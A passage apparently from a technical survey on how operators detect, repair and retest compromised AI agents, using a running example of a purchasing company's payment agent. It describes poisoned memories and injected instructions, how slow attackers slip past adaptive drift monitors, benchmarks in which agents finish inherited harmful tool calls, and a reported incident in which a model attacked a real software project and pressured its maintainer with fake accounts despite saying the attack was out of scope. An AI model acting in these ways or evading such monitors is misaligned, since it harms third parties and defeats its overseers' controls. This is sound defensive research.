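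Airlock contains the effects of a bad output but does not remove the output from the agents' memories. In the smart-home service, after the assistant had absorbed the bad schedule, it could no longer give an unaffected reply without a repair.

### Repairing the source and replaying the later steps

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds where contamination began, corrects it there and reruns the work that followed. The system represents a conversation as a graph with a node for each agent in each round. Links connect each agent to itself in the next round and to the agents that use its messages.

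A small neural network gives each point in the graph a risk score based only on what the agent said. The inspector, a language model, then explores the graph from the three points with the highest scores. At each step, it reads the messages, memory and tool results of neighbouring points, and either adds one of those points to the suspicious area or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks, where they knew the true path of the contamination.

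Another language model then judges whether each suspicious point is harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A harmful point with no harmful point before it counts as a source. PropGuard repairs each source according to its cause, for example by cleaning the memory or getting a new tool result. It then reruns every later step that depended on the source, in the original order. In the purchasing company, it would remove the false account number from Reader's memory, have Reader produce new findings, and ask Planner and Checker to redo their work.

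One published case shows why the search is necessary. Three of eight agents had poisoned memories and argued that light fixtures are not fixed assets. The honest agents began with a 5–3 majority for the right answer but lost it by the second round. Misleading risk scores led the inspector to start from three honest agents that had been exposed to the argument, but it still followed the links back to all three poisoned agents. PropGuard also mistook one honest agent for a source and had it answer again. Its new answer was still correct, and after the replay all eight agents agreed on the right answer. If PropGuard had isolated its suspects instead, the group would have lost an honest member.

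The researchers tested five attacks on four network shapes, with agents running on GPT-4o mini. The table shows their results averaged over the 20 combinations.

| Defence | Agents compromised | Tasks where the group withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 60% |
| G-Safeguard | 21% | 80% |
| PropGuard | 11% | 90% |

Some of this improvement comes from better detection. To isolate the benefit of repair, Yan and colleagues kept PropGuard's detection but removed the contaminated parts instead of repairing them. In randomly linked groups, this lowered the share of tasks that withstood the attack by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the attack, and raised the share of compromised agents by 3 to 4 points.

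These tasks suited repair because the agents mostly answered questions and could answer them again. GPT-4o mini is also a 2024 model, and newer agents may be misled in ways that the inspector has not learned to recognise. An operator could use PropGuard and Airlock together. Airlock can hold a payment within a fraction of a second, and a slower repair can then determine whether the payment should go ahead.

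### How much of the traced work needs repair

A trace finds all the work that used a bad input, but some of that work may still be correct. Suppose Planner concluded that a supplier was reliable because it had good reviews and a good delivery record, and either would have been enough. If the reviews turn out to be fake, the delivery record is still enough to support the conclusion.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how common this is with a simulated supply-chain assistant. It received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions that it later reused. After a correction, only about a quarter of the stored conclusions that depended on the corrected fact were wrong. On later questions where one of these wrong conclusions was relevant, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time if the conclusion was left in place and 99.6% of the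 time if the researchers removed it.

The researchers then had a language model record only the facts and earlier conclusions that materially supported each new conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these records left out about half of the true dependencies. Following them still reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair, while a random selection with the same number of links reached only about two-thirds. An incomplete record can work if it includes enough inputs to guarantee the conclusion by themselves, because the conclusion then can't change unless one of those inputs does.

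Selective records like these are better suited to repair than to quarantine, because a compromised agent could leave the malicious source out of its own record. The errors in this study were accidental. An operator can first quarantine everything in the full trace, then use the selective record only to decide what to rebuild.

MemoRepair follows a similar order. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, have it withdraw everything derived from a bad source before it repairs anything. It then chooses which items to rebuild by maximising

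Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ), summed over the items it rebuilds.

Here wᵢ is the value of item i, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. An item can return only if MemoRepair has also rebuilt every withdrawn item it depends on. This problem, too, reduces to a minimum cut. In tests, MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% as many items as a method that tried to repair everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost. Most withdrawn items stayed unavailable under either method, because many could not be rebuilt without the bad source. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use.

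### Rolling back the whole workflow

An operator who doesn't trust the trace could clear the agent's memory or rerun nearly everything. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 150 failures by GPT-4o agents in shopping, travel and customer service. The faulty memories were already identified for every method. A failure counted as fixed if the agent then gave the right answer, and as recurring if the agent failed again when given the same request with the repaired memory.

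| Method | Failures fixed | Fixed failures that recurred | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Clearing the memory did badly because the agents also lost the information they needed for the right answer. Rerunning nearly everything fixed no more failures than the selective method and needed about four times as many model calls, but its repairs lasted better. The selective method may be good enough for a routine error. After an attack on Payer, the company would probably prefer to rerun nearly everything, despite the extra calls.

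The selective method keeps an affected plan if at least one sound source supports any part of it, which would be dangerous for payments. It would keep a plan that takes its price from a valid catalogue and its account number from Reader's false note. Without this rule, the method fixed 88.0% of the failures and kept 98.6% of the good memories, so the company would lose little by turning the rule off.

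None of these methods can undo an action outside the system. Suppose Payer sends €1,200 to a supplier at 11:30, and the company then restores all its agents to their state at 11:00. Payer no longer has a record of the payment and may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may word the new request slightly differently, so the receiving service may not recognise it as a duplicate. Restoring an old state can also bring back a permission that the operator has since revoked. One proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and consults it after a restore, but someone has to identify in advance which actions are irreversible.

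There is little evidence about how well rollback works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published two months before Wang and colleagues' study, found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, and none of them had measured recovery. Until tests of recovery exist, the purchasing company should keep its record of payments and revoked permissions outside anything it rolls back, and compare that record with the bank's before Payer resumes work.

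## Testing whether an agent has left its intended operating state

Before Payer resumes work, the company needs to compare the agent's operating state with the known-good baseline. Some parts should match exactly. Others change during normal work, so the company can only judge whether they have changed more than usual.

| Part of the state | What the operator compares | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
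| Model | The files that hold the weights | Exact |
| Code and tools | The program files, the list of tools and their descriptions | Exact |
| Instructions | The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions | Exact |
| Memory and context | The content and origin of each entry | Exact for whether an entry changed, but not for whether the change is harmful |
| Behaviour | Answers and actions over many trials | Statistical |

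Surapani and colleagues recommend registering these parts before issuing the agent any credentials. Many operators may lack such a record. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 published studies of attacks on agents and found that incomplete records of the agents' state made the results harder to reproduce.

### Checking the fixed parts

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. The company can store the hashes of Payer's weights, code and system prompt, then recalculate and compare them each time Payer starts.

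*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tests exact checks in a simulated network of organisations whose agents send one another requests. Before an agent's model ran, software compared the model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. The table shows how often the system stopped each attack in up to 75 trials with five small or older models.

| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with the checks |
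|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Injected instructions | 52% | 52% |

Without the checks, an attack failed only when a model happened to refuse it. Nothing revealed that the model had been replaced, because the substitute did the job.

The checks depend on an accurate report of what is running. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the computer that hosts the agent produces this report, so a compromised host could report the approved hashes while running something else. Hardware attestation makes the report harder to fake. A protected chip records the hash of each component as it loads and signs the list with a key that software on the host cannot read. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the standard roles: an attester supplies the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts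 on the result. For Payer, these could be the computer it runs on, the company's security software and the bank.

Omega, a system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), applies this to whole agents. The user sends a fresh random number that the signed report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Omega measures the model and the agent's code, and after the task it also measures the input and result.

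An operator that rents its model through an online service usually cannot hash the weights. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the operator cannot rely on the model's name either. Unless the provider supplies an attestation, the operator has to look for changes in behaviour.

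### Credentials that depend on the agent's components

An ordinary credential keeps working after someone has tampered with the agent that holds it. In 2025, Nichols and colleagues proposed "integrity-bound authorization", in which an agent's permissions stop working if its components change. They compare it to a security chip that gives access to a computer's secrets only while the computer's configuration is unchanged. A simple version could calculate the agent's key as

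K = H(s, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄),

where s is a secret inside the chip, h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the model, code, instructions and tools, and H is another hash function. If someone edits Payer's instructions, the chip produces a different key and the bank rejects it. Nobody has to notice the edit first, which is the advantage over revoking a credential.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the check might also include an agent's context and behaviour. Neither could go into this formula, because both vary between runs and any difference changes the whole key. Legitimate updates would also lock the agent out until someone approved the new hashes, and an attacker who gained the power to approve updates could approve a malicious one. The proposal leaves open how to permit updates without creating this loophole.

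### Why matching hashes do not clear an agent

If Payer reads Reader's note with the false account number, its model, code, instructions and tools stay the same, so every hash matches and the key above still works. This is why, in the table, the checks made no difference to injected instructions. The company could also hash the shared memory, but that hash would change with every legitimate note, so there would be no approved value to compare it with.

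An agent's history alone can change what it does. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then put them under pressure to invest in companies with low emissions. They measured drift from the goal as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money invested for the goal − money invested against it) / total budget.

An agent that invests €80 for the goal and €20 against it has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models' drift stayed close to zero. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. So if the company replaces Payer but gives the new copy the old one's conversation, the new copy may continue the old one's mistakes.

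Some designs extend attestation to an agent's behaviour. AEGIS, described in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised task. Such limits catch only departures that someone anticipated, so an operator also needs a way to compare the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

### Comparing an agent's answers on two dates

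The simplest comparison counts changed decisions. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions of a system as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or asking a human. If Checker decides 100 test plans again and eight decisions differ, D is 0.08. The measure misses changes within an outcome. If Payer still pays but uses a different account, D stays at zero, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

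In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) compare the content of agents' answers and place the agents on a map called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). Testing whether Checker changed between March and June would take five steps.

1. On both dates, ask Checker and the other agents the same questions, several times each.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding, and average the embeddings for each question. This gives a table X of averages for each agent on each date.
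3. Calculate the distance ‖X − X′‖ between every two tables, including those of different agents and dates.
4. Place every agent on both dates on one map with only a few dimensions, so that distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible.
5. Measure how far Checker has moved. Then mix its March and June answers, divide them at random into two groups and measure again, many times. If the real move is larger than 95% of the random ones, conclude that Checker has changed.

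The last step is a permutation test. It allows for the fact that a language model rarely answers a question the same way twice.

Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. The language model stayed the same, but the agents looked up the members' Twitter posts, which accumulated between 2018 and 2024. The agents answered 100 questions each on public health, general politics and sweets. Their answers on public health shifted most in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51 for public health, 0.34 for politics and 0.01 for sweets. The questions about sweets were a control, since a general change in writing style would have affected those answers too. The company could similarly ask Checker about suppliers and payments, and add unrelated questions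 as a control.

In simulations, the test flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, although its target was 5%. It also cannot identify which component caused a change, but hashes can help. If Checker's answers have changed but the hashes of its fixed parts still match, its memory or context is the most likely cause.

### Telling ordinary drift from an anomaly

Comparing an agent's state at two dates is of limited use if the agent is supposed to learn, because the test also flags changes that come from learning. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) addresses this by continuously monitoring a whole group of agents.

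The method starts with a TDKPS map of every agent at every point in time. For each pair of times, it measures how much the group's arrangement on the map differs. It then uses these differences to place the times along a line, so that a single number, Sₜ, summarises the group at time t. If the group behaves similarly at two times, their numbers are close.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, then decides whether the latest number is unusual. It raises an alarm when

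|Sₜ − μₜ| > kσₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of S over a reference period, and k sets the sensitivity. A fixed chart always uses the same early period as its reference. An adaptive chart uses the most recent w measurements, so its idea of normal moves with the group.

Helm and colleagues tested both the fixed and adaptive charts on five GPT-4o mini agents that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions kept changing. Agents that never replaced what they had learned soon got only about 20% of those ten right, so some drift was necessary. The fixed chart repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned, while an adaptive chart with a window of 200 steps raised few alarms.

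The adaptive chart therefore separates ordinary drift from an anomaly only by speed, with no information about the cause. Suppose S normally varies around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and k is 3. A sudden jump to 2.5 sets off the alarm. If S instead rises by 0.001 at each step, it also reaches 2.5 after 500 steps, but it never exceeds its average over the previous 200 steps by more than about 0.1, so the alarm probably doesn't go off.

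The same thing happened when one of the five agents turned malicious and began giving a planted answer, eventually up to 75% of the time. The chart clearly detected the change when it happened over 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the group's number stayed largely within the limits, while the honest agents' accuracy fell and did not recover. In a larger simulation without language models, 100 slow attackers among 100,000 agents planted their answer in the memories of 57% of the others, yet the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs with no attackers.

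Helm and colleagues prove that an adaptive chart has this weakness if normal measurements are independent and do not drift. Once the window contains only data from after a shift, an alarm is no more likely than it was before the shift. Normal measurements in their simulations did not meet these conditions, but the simulations showed the same weakness. The researchers also conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

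The chart also summarises the whole group, so it does not identify the agent responsible. An operator using the chart live would have to fix the map's coordinates in advance, because the published version also uses later measurements to draw the map.

### Comparing what an agent does

An agent may answer questions as before but act differently. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's actions from outside, through the requests that programs make to the operating system. The record includes what happens inside any script the agent starts, whereas the agent's own log may show only that it ran a script.

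AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands the agent executed, the files it used and the computers it contacted. For each of these three types, it calculates what share of the total each item makes up, and compares runs a and b by

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b),

where pₐ and p_b are an item's shares in the two runs. Suppose Reader normally makes 80% of its connections to one supplier and 20% to another. Today the shares are 60% and 20%, and the other 20% go to an unknown computer. The similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. AgentSpy averages the results for the three types.

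Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than were runs in a set that included another task. But they chose the other task to be as different as possible, so the result does not show that AgentSpy would notice a slight change in an agent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, so an operator would need several baseline runs to learn how much a healthy agent varies.

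AgentSpy also has fixed rules against actions such as reading private keys or contacting unapproved computers. In a test with malicious skills, the agent carried out the harmful instruction in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14. They raised no alarm in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. In all four missed runs, the agent changed a project's settings within its permitted folder, which would have caused harm only later. A payment to a false account could escape both kinds of analysis, because Payer would use the same program and contact the same bank as usual.

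### Putting a number on drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. The measures fall into four weighted groups: consistency of responses (0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination with other agents (0.25), and behavioural limits such as output length and how often humans intervene (0.20). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the agent's first 20 interactions. An alarm sounds when the index, calculated over windows of 50 interactions, stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

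A combined score can hide a serious change. If Payer starts sending money to the wrong accounts, the measure that tracks the values it passes to its tools is the most likely to change. That measure has a weight of 0.25/3, so even if it fell from 1 to 0, the index would fall only to 0.92. Rath's results come entirely from simulations, so they do not show how quickly real agents drift.

Kaplan objects that most studies of drift report a rate without showing how much that rate would vary for an unchanged model. The remedy is to calibrate the test. The tester first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, then trains a known amount of drift into the model and checks whether the test detects it. If the test later finds no change, the tester states how large a change it could have missed.

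Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the questions would not have shown this shift.

When the Qwen model reasoned step by step before answering, it seemed no worse than a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. The same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when it answered without reasoning. If the company shortens Payer's reasoning to save money, it should treat this as a change of operating state and test Payer again.

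### How many probes a test needs

Suppose a healthy Checker mishandles 2% of test plans and a compromised one mishandles 10%. Over 60 test plans, the healthy agent makes 1.2 mistakes on average and the compromised one makes six. If the company fails any Checker that makes four or more mistakes, it will fail a healthy one about 3% of the time and a compromised one about 86% of the time. About 60 test plans are enough to tell these two rates apart fairly well.

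The 60 plans have to differ in more than wording. Kaplan words each question six ways but treats the six versions as one unit in the statistics because their answers are related. Ten plans, each worded six ways, would be a much weaker test than 60 different plans.

Rare faults need far more probes than common ones. If a fault appears on a share q of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random probes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of seeing it, n must be at least ln 0.1 / ln(1 − q).

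| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Probes for a 90% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 |

Sixty random probes have a 0.6% chance of revealing a fault that affects one input in 10,000. Even 23,025 may be too few to find a backdoor, since an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance.

A clean result also doesn't rule out a low error rate. If Checker makes no mistakes in 60 tests, the company can rule out an error rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean tests.

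### What a result says about a flagged agent

In the earlier detector example, about 87 of every 1,000 flagged agents (9%) were compromised. Suppose the company gives all 1,000 a test that 95% of healthy agents pass, but only 10% of compromised agents do.

| | Compromised | Healthy | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 87 | 913 | 9% |
| Agents that fail | 78 | 46 | 63% |
| Agents that pass | 9 | 867 | 1% |

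If 90% of compromised agents and 5% of uncompromised agents fail a test, a failure multiplies the odds of compromise by 18 (0.90/0.05), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.11 (0.10/0.95). If one failure puts the chance of compromise at 63%, a failure on a second, independent test with the same failure rates would raise it to 97%.

In that example, an agent that passes the test still has about a 1% chance of being compromised, twice the average rate of 0.5%. In the earlier calculation for Payer, a compromised agent would cost €5,000 in the next hour, and holding all payments for that hour would cost €50. At that 1% chance, the expected loss from letting payments continue is also about €50, so passing the test does not clearly justify restoring all of Payer's permissions at once.

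These figures depend on the kind of compromise. If the fault appears on one input in 10,000, a short test catches almost none of the compromised agents, and an agent that passes still has about a 9% chance of being compromised. The same is true if a compromised agent recognises the test and behaves well until it ends.

### Returning an agent to work

Since no test can fully clear a suspect agent, the company should keep as little of the old Payer as possible. It could start a new Payer from a validated template, as Nichols and colleagues suggest, check its hashes and issue new credentials. It would not pass on the old conversation, given what Menon and colleagues found. If the company suspects the model itself, the template has to use a different model, because a clone would have the same weights. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it and want its audit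 records kept in both cases, so the old Payer's history would remain available to investigators.

The new Payer would still read the old shared memory, so the company has to clean that memory too. Deleting a bad entry may not be enough. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the entry's content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, and return from there.

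*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes using weak, indirect cues to expose poisoned entries and suppressing only those entries, which preserves more of the useful memory. But any poisoned entry this method misses stays in use. For an agent that spends money, it is safer to start with an empty memory and add only entries the company can trace to a trusted source, such as its own supplier records. The company should rebuild summaries and indexes from those entries.

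The company should retest the agent after restoring its memory, because a test with an empty memory would miss a problem that the memory brings back. The retest should use the original baseline questions along with new ones, and include tasks that require tools. Kaplan recounts a 2025 study in which further safety training made a misaligned model look safe in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

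If Payer passes, the company can restore its permissions in stages. At first, Payer would only prepare payments for the manager to approve. Next, it could make small payments to established accounts, and only later pay new suppliers. The supervised stage also tests Payer on many more real payments. After 300 correct payments in a row, the company could rule out an error rate above about 1%, if the manager checks the account numbers against an independent record. If Payer failed at any stage, the company would suspend it again.

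### Learning or induced drift

Once Payer is back at work, it learns about new suppliers and prices, and its baseline becomes outdated. If the company keeps the old baseline, legitimate learning will set off alarms, but if it updates the baseline automatically, an attacker can gradually shift it.

One compromise is to keep two baselines. A recent one would catch sudden changes, while a fixed one would show how far the agent has moved in total. Only a person could renew the fixed baseline, after reviewing what had changed. Helm and colleagues similarly suggest running an adaptive chart together with a detector that adds up small deviations, so that an attacker would have to evade both. They don't expect this to solve the problem if both detectors learn what is normal from recent data.

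The provenance check described earlier can show whether a new fact, such as an account number, came from an approved source. But a gradual change in how readily Checker approves plans may have hundreds of small causes, most of them legitimate, so the person who renews the fixed baseline may accept the attacker's influence as part of normal behaviour.

Bridgeford and Helm propose that future tests learn an agent's normal rate of change and flag only departures from it. An attacker already active during this learning period would also affect the learned rate.

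## Testing whether an agent resists compromised peers

Payer could match its baseline in every respect and still pay a fraudster because Planner told it to. An exposure test checks for this by running the agent several times on the same task, with the same model, goal, tools and starting data. The peer's work is sound in some runs and contains something harmful in others. If nothing else differs, any rise in harmful actions is due to the harmful content.

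The tester should count actions and ignore promises. Payer might write that a new account number looks suspicious and then pay into it anyway.

### RogueHandoff-20

Wu and colleagues released the RogueHandoff-20 benchmark in September 2026. It has 20 scenarios from office and technical work, such as refunds, medical communication and software releases. In each one, the agent has two tools for looking up the facts, including why a certain action is forbidden. It also has a tool that carries out that action and one that resolves the matter safely.

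The researchers produced bad work on demand with a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B that rarely refuses harmful requests. The model received a malicious request, looked up the facts and issued a call to the harmful tool. The researchers froze the record before that call ran, then tested other agents under three conditions.

| Condition | What the tested agent receives |
|---|---|
| Normal | A legitimate task |
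| Direct request | The malicious request |
| Inherited work | The malicious request, the first model's research and its pending harmful call, then the instruction "Continue" |

The service that carries out the actions keeps a record that the agent cannot edit. Harm counts only if the tested agent itself makes the exact forbidden change after it takes over. The pending call never runs. A trial run or a call with the wrong details counts only as an attempt.

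| Model | Normal | Direct request | Inherited work | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The Qwen row should be read separately because the same modified model wrote the bad work. For the other models, inherited work led to harm in 40% to 85% of scenarios, 30 to 45 percentage points more than the direct request. With DeepSeek, nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful and none the other way, which is hard to explain by chance. A service offering GPT-5.5 could not accept an unfinished tool call, so the researchers described the call in text, and harm rose from 21% to 53%.

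The unfinished action seems to matter more than the amount of bad work. When Wu and colleagues cut the inherited record off partway, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in only 6 of 60 runs. All six were among the 22 runs whose shortened record still ended with a complete tool call. In the other 38, the record broke off in the middle of text.

DeepSeek did no harm in any of its 60 shortened runs, but it didn't resist the bad work either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the matter unresolved in the other 38. DeepSeek would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harm, although it never used the safe tool.

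Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent taking over a task get new authorisation for any action that changes something. If Payer crashes with a payment half prepared, its replacement should therefore discard the payment and check with the manager.

### What synthetic exposure leaves untested

RogueHandoff-20 presents the bad work as the agent's own preceding work, with no message from a named colleague. An agent may be more willing to continue what looks like its own plan than to obey Planner, or less willing if Planner has authority over it. The inherited record also combines facts, a plan and a pending action. Wu and colleagues propose testing all eight combinations of these three parts, along with a harmless pending action as a control. That control would be valuable because the benchmark currently includes no sound inherited work, so it can't show whether an agent that rejects bad work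 would reject good work too.

Each model also attempted each scenario only once per condition. A model with no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could have a true rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence. One model wrote all the bad work, and other models' natural failures may look different. The benchmark stops after a single handoff, so it doesn't measure whether an agent that accepts bad work passes it on.

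### Vaccinating agents with false memories

An operator whose agents fail an exposure test could try to make them more resistant. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and an agent that controlled a robot. After the agents started work, the researchers gave one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion and checked whether the instruction reached the robot.

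The study compared two kinds of defence. The first was a set of safety instructions telling every agent to beware of suspicious messages. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory placed at the start of the agent's history, in which it had received a malicious request and handled it safely. The requests in these memories were unrelated ones, such as sending the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others.

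A separate experiment measured cooperation as the share of odd but harmless requests that agents carried out. The table shows average results across five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
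| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions reduced cooperation by 26 to 35 percentage points, so the "tax" in the title does apply to them. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion, but the agents carried out only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the paper's general warning that defences tend to reduce it doesn't fit the vaccine results.

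The vaccines were less consistent at preventing explosions. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half the runs with or without the passive vaccine, but in only 14% with the active one. On average, the active vaccine did about two to three points better than the instructions, a difference that could be chance.

These results come from simple attacks in early 2025 and may not carry over to current models. The cooperation measure also shows only whether a single agent goes along with an unusual request, not whether the laboratory gets its work done.

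A company that wanted to vaccinate Payer could give it a false first memory in which it received an urgent request to change a supplier's account, refused, and reported the request to the manager. Poisoned memory works the same way, so the company would have to include the false entry in Payer's baseline. Otherwise a later state test might flag it, or someone cleaning the memory might delete it.

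### A proposed immune system

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, go much further and propose a complete set of defences in six layers (L0 to L5), modelled on the body's immune system. They call the design a conceptual framework and report no experiments, but other researchers have tested defences that resemble parts of it.

| Layer | Proposed defence | Similar defence that others have tested |
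|---|---|---|
| L0, hardware | A chip that proves the agent's identity and software | Exact checks of the model, tools and instructions, but without the chip |
| L1, barrier | Sandboxes and filters outside the model | Turning off a container's network to block messages |
| L2, innate | Fixed rules and behavioural baselines | AgentSpy's rules and comparisons between runs |
| L3, adaptive | New vaccines created after an attack | Peigné and colleagues' vaccines, written in advance |
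| L4, ecological | Checks on messages and trust between agents | DynaTrust's juries and trust scores |
| L5, collective | Vaccines that agents share with one another | Sharing trust scores by gossip, but not vaccines |

The tests of separate parts do not show that the layers would work together. The least tested part is also the most ambitious. When an agent meets a new attack, software would propose a vaccine, try it out and distribute it to other agents. Some vaccines would be rules or prompts. Others would change how the model computes, for example by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state:

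h ← h + αs.

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, s is the difference between its typical states for harmful and harmless prompts, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. In principle, an attacker could not use text to persuade the model to drop this change, although that might work against a written rule.

Before software releases a vaccine, it would measure the "autoimmunity rate", the share of harmless actions that the vaccine blocks. Shen and colleagues suggest a limit of 1% to 5%. When attacks are rare, even 1% could be too high. If one in 1,000 of Payer's actions is harmful, and a vaccine blocks every harmful action and 1% of harmless ones, about ten of every eleven blocked actions will be harmless.

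They measure whether an agent's tool use is legitimate by the share of its actions that it has authority to take, weighted by how sensitive each action is. Like the permission checks described earlier, this measure would miss a payment to the wrong account.

Sharing vaccines would also create a new trust link to every agent. A signature can prove which agent sent a vaccine, but a compromised agent may have a valid signature. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agents might distribute malicious vaccines. In their protocol, receiving agents check the signature first, and software audits the vaccine's effects only after it is in use. It would be safer for the operator to test every shared vaccine on an isolated agent before any other agent loads it.

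### Where the comparison with biology helps and misleads

The comparison with immunity suggests testing for false alarms, since an immune system can harm the body by attacking healthy cells. It also suggests testing resistance separately from exposure, because a healthy agent may never have received a bad message.

But unlike many people who recover from an infection, an agent keeps no immunity after its context is reset.

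The distinction between "self" and "non-self" fits agents poorly too. Shen and colleagues use it to separate outside threats from the agent's own goals and integrity. But a false account number can arrive from a trusted colleague through an approved channel, and in cases of misconduct the harmful plan comes from the agent itself, so neither is foreign. The number is wrong only because it differs from the supplier's real account number, which an immune system inside Payer has no access to.

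Another difference affects the tests themselves. A virus does not behave better because a doctor is watching, but an agent may.

### Agents that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. The tests ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

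This was misconduct by the model itself, with no compromised peer involved, but the investigation shows how to replay an incident and how hard the result can be to interpret. When the model's context fills up, it reads a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions.

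With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they said that doing so would cause harm. Payer's answer about whether it would pay a suspicious account may therefore not match what it does, so the test needs to give it such an account to pay.

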